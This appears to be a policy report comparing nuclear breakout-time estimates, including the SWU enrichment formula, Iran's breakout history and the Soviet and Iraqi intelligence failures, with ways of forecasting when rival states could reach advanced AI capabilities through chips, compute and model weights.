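# Can Nuclear Breakout Estimates Be Applied to Rivals' AI? Chips, Compute and Model Weights Compared with Fissile Material

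## Why nuclear forecasting is used as a model for AI

A nuclear breakout estimate is a forecast of how soon a state could have enough material for a bomb. Analysts base it on how much suitable uranium or plutonium the state already holds and how fast its plants can make more. In the best-known case, Iran accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal that would give the world at least a year's warning of an attempt to build a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described this warning time as the shorthand measure of the deal's value.

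Governments now face a similar question about artificial intelligence. American officials would like to know when China will have a system that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, or do the work of a team of AI researchers. Chinese officials presumably wonder the same about the United States. Policy depends on the answer. For instance, if American companies slowed down to work on safety, how quickly would Chinese ones catch up? In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this question matters more than the size of today's gap. They divide China's capabilities into those it could sustain with its own chips, talent and data, and those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and the outputs of American models.

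Nuclear analysts have a settled method for answering such a question, but nobody has one for AI. The nuclear method starts from physical things that an outsider can try to count and produces an estimate in weeks or months that a minister can act on. Some people have therefore begun to apply it to AI, replacing uranium with chips, computing power or trained models. Whether that works depends on how alike the two technologies are in the features the calculation relies on, and identifying those features requires knowing roughly how a bomb and an AI model are made.

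### Fissile material

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one splitting atom split others. Bombs use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, neither of which can be mined. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactor fuel and around 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium.

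The two kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1 percent. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* (2026), a proposal on LessWrong, puts the speed at 50,000 to 100,000 revolutions per minute. One centrifuge separates very little, so an enrichment plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them in sequence. Plutonium forms in a working reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it from the spent fuel.

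Fissile material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to get. A state also needs a weapon design, precisely shaped explosives and a way to deliver the weapon, but the basic physics has been public for decades and most countries still have no bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points to historical cases in which access to design information was not enough. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive, take years to build and need specialised parts that few suppliers make. An outsider who knows how fast a state can produce the material can therefore make a reasonable estimate of the earliest date at which a bomb could exist, even without knowing much about the rest of the programme.

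### How an AI model gets made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers typically start with random weights, so the model produces nonsense until it is trained. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training use human ratings, or tasks with checkable answers such as programming problems, to make the model more useful.

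Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute. All three require skilled people. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for training it, and better ones produce a more capable model from the same resources. Compute is computing power, measured in operations performed or chips available. Developers train a leading model by running an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations on thousands of connected AI chips (processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic) in a data centre.

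Training produces a file containing the model's weights. To use the model, someone loads that file onto chips and gives the model an input. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, so a developer can run many copies at once. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that a developer releases for anyone to download and run. It lists the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among those that have released such weights.

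An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. There is no exact equivalent for an AI model, because its weights look much the same whether it is capable or useless. The nearest substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, because a test that separates good models from bad ones may be too easy for all models two years later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

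Sastry and colleagues compare how enriched uranium and AI models are produced. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, a concentrated powder, which enrichment turns into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow and expensive, and an outsider might be able to monitor it.

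They also note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data, and that a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead likens compute to fissile material itself. The choice of analogy hardly matters for a rule about who may buy chips, but it matters quite a lot for a forecast. Uranium used in one bomb is not available for the next, whereas a cluster of chips that has finished training one model can start on another the same day. An analyst can therefore learn something from a count of chips about how fast a rival can work, but much less about how much progress the rival has made.

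### Who draws the comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison between AI and nuclear technology ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and media accounts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others refer to the nuclear controls that came later. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one modelled on the US regulator of nuclear plants. The comparison can therefore refer to two quite different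 things, a crash programme to develop a technology first or a system for inspecting and regulating it.

The academic literature is just as mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The obvious objection to all this work is that the two technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this objection forcefully. It mainly argues that AI has no input whose supply a few countries can cut off, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium, and that trained models are software, which people can copy indefinitely.

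Hatz replies that most useful applications of the analogy never required the two technologies to be closely alike. Her central finding is that researchers use the nuclear case for several purposes besides copying its policies. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, and they draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and some conclude that rivals will not accept an AI scheme that freezes one country's lead. Researchers also cite the ambition of such plans as evidence that governments can seriously discuss radical options. Even a difference between the technologies can be useful if it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

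### Controlling, verifying and forecasting

Grouping the methods borrowed from nuclear forecasting by their purpose is more useful for estimating when a rival could reach a given AI capability.

The nuclear comparison is used partly to argue for controlling inputs. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by restricting fissile material and the equipment that makes it, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the same way, mainly to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes an international agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" built on existing export controls. (The NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Chips are the suggested starting point because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance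 of AI Compute* (2026) accepts the parallel with nuclear material but notes that border guards cannot detect chips in the same way, because chips are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

Another reason is the need to verify agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying, and nuclear inspectors have long experience of that problem. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from that experience, including that good verification avoids worst-case thinking and that definitions are tedious but critical. Hatz describes earlier work by Mauricio Baker, who argued that verifying an AI treaty might become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips and developed the techniques in advance.

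Forecasting tries to estimate when a rival could reach a given capability. Sastry and colleagues include a version of it in their list of policy ideas, suggesting that public information about quantities of compute could be used to estimate what an actor's AI can do now and will be able to do later. Forecasting is a much smaller part of the literature than the other two. None of Hatz's four problem areas is about timing a rival, partly because she excluded works that made no recommendation about governance or reducing risk, a rule that would have excluded pure forecasts.

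Some proposals also depend on forecasts even though forecasting is not their stated subject. The AI Frontiers commentary grants that export controls delay competitors, and anyone planning to use that delay needs to know how long it will last. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project before it nears completion, which works only if the saboteur can tell how close the project is. The clearest case is *AI breakout time*, which begins with a plan for an enforceable pause, because negotiators would need a forecast before they could write the treaty. The paper would limit permitted AI so that a cheat would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It sets the target that high because the estimate is so uncertain that a shorter target might turn out to mean a few months.

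The rest of this report is about forecasting. It discusses input controls and verification where they affect forecasts. For example, an analyst could use a chip register set up for a treaty to find out how many chips a rival holds.

Hatz's defence of the analogy is probably also weakest for forecasting. Analysts who apply the concept of deterrence to AI can learn something from finding that it fits poorly. But if they take a nuclear breakout calculation and substitute chips for uranium, they will get an equally precise-looking date whether or not the calculation fits. The analogy therefore has to hold in some detail, at least for the features of fissile material that the nuclear method relies on.

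The main rivals are the United States and China, which together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI compute in 2024, according to Klyman and Piliero. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

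## How a nuclear breakout time is calculated, and what it assumes

A breakout time is the time a country would need to make the material for one bomb. It does not include the time to build the bomb, although politicians and journalists often talk as if it did. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) points out that every country has a breakout time, including countries with no interest in nuclear weapons.

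For a state that enriches uranium, an analyst first sets the amount of weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb, then finds out how much uranium the state already has and how enriched it is. The analyst uses a formula to calculate the remaining enrichment work, then divides it by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year to get the breakout time.

### How much material a bomb needs

Most analysts start from the "significant quantity". The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines it as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At 90 percent enrichment, just under 28 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

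Other publications give different numbers, mostly because they measure slightly different things. The IAEA allows for material lost in manufacturing, so its figure is larger than the amount that ends up in the bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common belief that this figure is the minimum a bomb needs, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium per bomb, of which 16 reach the finished core, because a design that circulated on the black market called for that amount. They also mention experts who think 7 kilograms would be enough for a smaller explosion.

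Using 20 kilograms instead of 28 shortens every calculated breakout time by more than a quarter, even though the state's centrifuges are the same. The official figure is hard to revise because it determines how often inspectors must visit. Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, which the IAEA could not easily afford.

### Measuring the work of enrichment

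An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and splits it into an enriched stream (the product) and a depleted one (the tails). No uranium disappears on the way. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

$$F = P + W, \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear energy, derives the amount of feed from these two equations. Effort needs another idea, which the physicist Paul Dirac developed in 1941. FAS's *Separation Theory* explains it as the "value" of a batch of uranium, meaning its mass multiplied by a function V(x) of its enrichment. Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

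$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. S therefore includes the work of depleting the tails as well as enriching the product. It is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one separative work unit (SWU). The measure is useful because the energy and equipment a plant needs are roughly proportional to it.

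Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute applied the formula using a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb test. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 170 SWU and 288 kilograms of feed if 0.4 percent uranium-235 is left in the tails. A significant quantity therefore takes about 4,700 SWU. Leaving only 0.3 percent in the tails would take less natural uranium but more work, about 5,400 SWU.

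### A worked example

In 2015, shortly before the nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, calculated Iran's breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He estimated that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium would take about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. At 1 SWU per machine per year, they could do 9,000 SWU a year, so 5,000 SWU would take 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

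However, the average IR-1 had been doing somewhere between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and Iran had another 9,000 or so that it was not running. Redoing the division with those figures gives quite different answers:

| Centrifuges running | SWU per machine per year | Months to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 9,000 | 0.75 | 8.9 |
| 18,000 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 18,000 | 0.75 | 4.4 |

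All four rows start from natural uranium, but Iran already had several tons enriched to 3.5 percent. Heinonen calculated that starting from this stock would cut the breakout time to three months with 9,000 centrifuges, or four to six weeks with all 18,000.

The starting stock makes such a difference because most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, the plant must remove about 965 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 35. To reach 90 percent, it must remove only about 27 more. A real plant also loses some uranium-235 in the tails, but the pattern is the same. In Henderson's figures, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium at 3.67 percent and under 18 from uranium at 19.75 percent. A state with enough 20 percent uranium has already done about 90 percent of the enrichment work.

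By the time uranium is enriched to 60 percent, almost all the work of making it weapons-grade is done. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that producing material for five bombs would take about 19,500 SWU starting from natural uranium, but only 560 starting from Iran's 60 percent stock.

### Real plants are slower than the formula

The formula gives the work an ideal plant would need. Centrifuges run in linked groups called cascades, which pass enriched gas forward and depleted gas back. In an ideal cascade, streams of different enrichment never mix, so no separation is undone. Iran's cascades were far from ideal. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), warn that simple ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate breakout times for a programme like Iran's.

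Their own calculator draws on several years of computer simulations with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. It models Iran enriching in four steps, to 3.5 percent, 20 percent, 60 percent and then weapons grade, and allows for breakages and other inefficiencies. Its estimates can be much longer than those from simple division. For a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model, each doing 3.6 SWU a year, simple division gives about 1.8 months to turn 3.5 percent uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The calculator gives 3.1 months.

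Albright and Burkhard describe even the corrected number as a realistic minimum, or a credible worst case, because they think there is too much uncertainty to support an average. "Four months" is therefore not an estimate of when the material will probably exist.

Capacity can also change during the breakout. The 2015 deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and keep thousands more in storage. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it laughable to suppose that Iran would leave the spare machines there. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran wouldn't leave them in storage, but says that installing and balancing centrifuges takes time. At its fastest, Iran had installed about 5,000 in one year and 6,000 in the next.

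Breakout time depends heavily on which centrifuges Iran takes out of storage. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives 12.4 months under the deal if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s, close to the US government's figure of a year. If Iran also reinstalls its 1,000 stored IR-2ms, which they consider more likely, the time falls to seven or eight months. The deal's best-known number therefore assumed that a fairly small group of centrifuges would stay in storage, an assumption the deal's supporters did not publicize.

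### Iran's estimate from 2013 to 2026

Before the interim agreement of November 2013, the usual estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted or converted its stockpile of that material.

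The 2015 deal cut Iran's operating centrifuges to 5,060 for ten years. For fifteen years, it also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms of gas. These limits raised the breakout estimate to about 12 months. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and by mid-2020 estimates ranged from three to six months.

After that, the estimated breakout time became so short that it was no longer very informative. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that by May 2025 its declared plants could make enough material for five bombs in about a week.

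After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran Watch concluded that nobody could predict how long a breakout would take, and offered scenarios instead. If Iran used its uranium enriched to 60 percent and about 3,100 centrifuges at a secret site, it could produce material for five bombs in 15 days. If it had only natural uranium and about 1,000 centrifuges, it would need more than four years. Neither estimate includes the time to build the site.

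The two countries began attacking Iran again in February 2026. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that two months of this war had not changed American intelligence agencies' estimate of how long Iran would need to finish a weapon. They had put it at three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and nine months to a year after them. These figures cover producing the material and building the bomb, while the 12 months of the 2015 deal covers only the material, so comparing them doesn't show whether Iran was any closer to a bomb's worth of material in 2026 than in 2016.

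As of November 2026 the formula still works, but outsiders no longer have reliable numbers for its main inputs. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also cannot verify what happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran held before the first strikes. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes one detailed assessment in which 265 to 287 kilograms are buried at Isfahan, perhaps 80 are at Fordow and the rest is at Natanz. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections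 to advance towards a weapon.

### What a breakout time leaves out

The biggest omission from a breakout time is the work of building the bomb. A state has to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, and combine it with explosives and detonators that work together. The IAEA estimates that making finished metal parts from compounds of highly enriched uranium takes one to three weeks, but it assumes that all the facilities exist, that the state has tested the processes, and that it has already built and tested every non-nuclear part.

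Estimates of how long Iran would need to make a complete weapon, not just the uranium for one, vary widely. Former US officials have estimated about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that, before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence estimated one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could make a crude device in 15 days. Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as a weapon.

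Another disagreement concerns how much Iran had already done. In January 2025 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used China's first bomb to argue that Iran could finish a weapon three to five weeks after it had the uranium. In *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran's short timeline*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) object that this holds only if every other component is ready, as it was in China, and that no serious student of Iran's programme believes Iran is at that stage. They estimate that Iran would need about six months to build a crude weapon after deciding to do so. Even if Iran had already spent four months preparing in secret, they think it would take at least twice as long as the article claimed to finish a weapon once it had the uranium.

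Their objection seems right, since the IAEA's short conversion times depend on the same generous assumption. But it is hard to know how far Iran had got, because work on the other components can be done in a laboratory, where outsiders are much less likely to notice it than a hall full of centrifuges.

A first bomb may not be much use, either. FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, argued in 2015 that a state with enough uranium for one bomb could test it and have nothing left, or keep it untested and have few people believe it worked. FPRI therefore distinguishes nominal breakout time from the time needed to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. Enough material for two bombs would suffice only if the test succeeded, and even three would be a gamble, because Iran's programme had seldom got things right at the first attempt. To put the weapon on a missile, the state must also make it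 small and light enough. Lincy and Milhollin partly deal with this by calculating breakout time for five warheads, the number Iran originally planned.

Secret plants are a more serious problem for the method, because an analyst can only count known centrifuges and uranium. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would fit in the area of two hockey rinks and could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in four months. The calculation is most reliable for inspected sites, but they observe that no country has ever diverted material from such sites to build a bomb quickly, probably because it would expect to be caught and attacked.

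A breakout time of one year gives other countries less than a year to respond. Heinonen expected that if Iran tried to conceal its activities, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, a second set would take at least another month, and arguments would add further delay.

A breakout time does not measure whether a government wants a bomb. Iran's estimated breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran's leaders had moved towards building a weapon. American officials disagreed about how much weight to give intent. According to Just Security, CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators in June 2025 that knowing Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a bomb was of limited use, and compared the country to a football team that had already marched 99 yards. That is a reasonable argument for worrying about a short breakout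 time, but it does not make the breakout time a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb.

### The six conditions

Analysts can nevertheless get a useful estimate for enrichment, at least when inspectors have access. They can do so because six conditions hold, some of them much better than others:

1. The product requires a scarce input. This holds very well, since no nuclear bomb works without fissile material and making the material is usually the hardest step.
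2. Outsiders can count the stock. This holds well for uranium and centrifuges at inspected sites and badly for secret ones, and in Iran it has largely failed since June 2025.
3. Analysts know the rate at which the input becomes the product. The SWU formula is exact for an ideal plant, and experience with older centrifuges lets analysts correct it reasonably well for real ones, though newer models are harder to judge.
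4. Nobody can copy the product. This holds completely, because a second bomb needs its own fissile material, and a state that gives some away has less left.
5. The milestone stays fixed. This holds mostly by convention: bomb designs need different amounts, but the significant quantity does not change from one year to the next.
6. One actor decides. This holds well, because a single government controls the enrichment plants and would have to order the breakout, even though the calculation cannot predict whether it will.

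## What the nuclear record shows about estimates based on material

American analysts began estimating the Soviet Union's progress towards a bomb from its uranium supplies in the 1940s. Two of the best-known forecasts that depended on the material, or on a way of making it, were for the Soviet Union in 1949 and Iraq before 1991. Both were badly wrong, for rather different reasons.

### The Soviet bomb

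The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In July, a joint committee of American intelligence agencies had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable one at mid-1953. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet secrecy had cut off the scientific papers analysts hoped to rely on, so they started with uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. The Americans and British also took control of foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate Soviet reserves.

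In a July 1949 covering memo, Gordon Arneson of the State Department estimated the Soviet supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the country, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. That left only 100 to 150 tons from the Soviet Union itself. But the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946, and Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed.

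US analysts did have a strong indirect clue. From December 1946, sources reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany was making calcium metal for the Soviets, with output soon planned at 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal, and nobody could find another use for so much of it. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls working on the estimates. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore figures implied they probably had 850 tons of uranium and at most 1,320.

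The analysts trusted the ore figures, which Lowenhaupt calls hubris. By June 1947 they had noticed that the calcium suggested two large reactors, but they decided that Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size and concluded that the programme was going badly.

Wrong ore estimates were probably only part of the reason for the wrong date, though Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed them a month after the test. A first bomb does not need much ore. On Lowenhaupt's figures, a ton of uranium yields 200 to 400 grams of plutonium in a reactor, so the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity would take 20 to 40 tons. A reactor needs more uranium than that to run at all, but 850 tons was plenty. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* raised the figure for Soviet reserves. It concluded from this that the Soviets could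 have more bombs by 1955, not that they could have a first one sooner.

The ore count therefore mainly limited analysts' estimates of the size of the Soviet arsenal. It affected their estimates of the date indirectly, by giving them a reason to dismiss evidence that the programme was large and well advanced.

The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb largely on the American timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would then work at American speed, which gave January 1950. The Soviet pilot reactor had actually started on Christmas Day 1946. The Americans took about 31 months from their pilot reactor to their first test, and adding the same interval to the true Soviet starting date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the first Soviet test. Such a close match must be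 partly luck. Still, the analysts would have gained more from learning when the pilot reactor started than from a better survey of Soviet ore.

They were also unsure which kind of reactor to look for. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that making plutonium required uranium and large quantities of either heavy water or pure graphite. Arneson had definite proof of a big heavy-water programme but not even a low-grade rumour of suitable graphite. He wrote that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He did not rule out graphite, and the first Soviet production reactor used it. Lowenhaupt finds it odd in retrospect that nobody inferred the use of graphite from the calcium, which was purer than a heavy-water reactor required.

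Arneson noted that military planners wanted a safe estimate, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, its earliest possible date was about ten months too late. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded from the explosion that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

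Other forecasts were much less accurate. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, contrasts the agencies' date of 1953 with the views of General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and of Truman, who thought they would never build a bomb. Groves also reasoned partly from material. He had led the wartime effort to buy up the world's high-grade ore, and he believed the Soviets had little usable uranium. The agencies' first estimate, in October 1946, was a range of 1950 to 1953, based on very little evidence. Steury points out that nearly three years of further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate, mainly by shifting weight towards 1953. Reasoning from material therefore did not reliably help. It contributed to Groves's estimate of 20 years, and the agencies' later forecast, which relied on it, was less accurate than their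 rough first guess with its wide range.

### Iraq and Iran

In Iraq, analysts watched the wrong machines. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Western governments looked for purchases of centrifuge parts, while IAEA inspectors checked the highly enriched fuel for Iraq's research reactors. Both were sensible to watch, because Iraq did buy centrifuge parts abroad and, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, started a crash plan to extract bomb material from the reactor fuel.

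But Iraq had put its largest effort into electromagnetic enrichment. In this method, a machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve, so they land in a different collector from the uranium-238. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to cheaper methods and published much of the technology. Few people expected any country to go back to calutrons in the 1980s. This made them attractive to Iraq, which could make much of the equipment itself and buy many of the other parts without being noticed.

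During the 1991 Gulf War, allied aircraft bombed the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, without knowing what it was. After the war, a defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks hauling away calutron parts while guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. It was still far from having enough calutron material for a bomb, so the mistake did not lead to a surprise test. But even if an analyst had counted every Iraqi centrifuge correctly and applied the SWU formula, the resulting estimate would have covered only a secondary part of the programme.

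New methods cause the same difficulty as forgotten ones. When GE Hitachi planned a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, the risk that the technology would spread was potentially significant but extremely hard to evaluate, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

A decade after missing the calutrons, American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, but it wanted them for artillery rockets. Aluminium tubes were a good clue to North Korea's centrifuge programme, though. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery describes how North Korea ordered tubes with tell-tale dimensions before it learned to make centrifuges itself. He thinks governments could have constrained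 the programme if they had handled this intelligence better.

The estimate of Iran's nuclear material was sound while inspectors had access, but Iran did not build a bomb even when its breakout time had fallen to days.

### Whether analysts usually guess too high or too low

Researchers have looked for a pattern across more cases, but they disagree even about its direction. Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their work, found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. It attributed this mainly to policy, and less to culture and how the agencies were organised. Koch's *Weapons grade* reported Montgomery's count in 2010 as nine overestimates in 16 cases, including Libya,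 North Korea and Iran. Montgomery argued that warnings about North Korea had become more ominous as American policy towards it hardened.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports nearly the reverse. He compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War and found that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that when agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

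Some of this disagreement probably arises because Montgomery gave a verdict on each country, while Bollfrass's percentages refer to individual estimates. If analysts exaggerated a country's progress for three years and judged it correctly for twenty, their record on that country could be a failure by Montgomery's method and mostly a success by Bollfrass's. Verdicts can also change. In 2010 Montgomery considered the American claim about North Korean uranium enrichment dubious, but in his later essay he says North Korea was probably making its own centrifuges by 2009.

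Neither study isolates the forecasts that started from material, so neither shows whether counting material made forecasts more accurate. Bollfrass did find, however, that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence assessments, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of open sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Assessments were worse for large, complex programmes, and collecting more information did not seem to fix this. They were also worse for programmes that imported a lot, though one might expect foreign purchases to leave a trail.

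### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

A material estimate is easier to make if a state has to buy its machines from a few suppliers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that states have long not had to do this for centrifuges. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled parts. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. MIT News reports his finding that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

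If Kemp is right, an analyst cannot use a state's imports to estimate an upper limit on how much uranium it can enrich. Searching for the plants may not help much either, since he also thinks the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. He suggests policy should focus more on why states want bombs.

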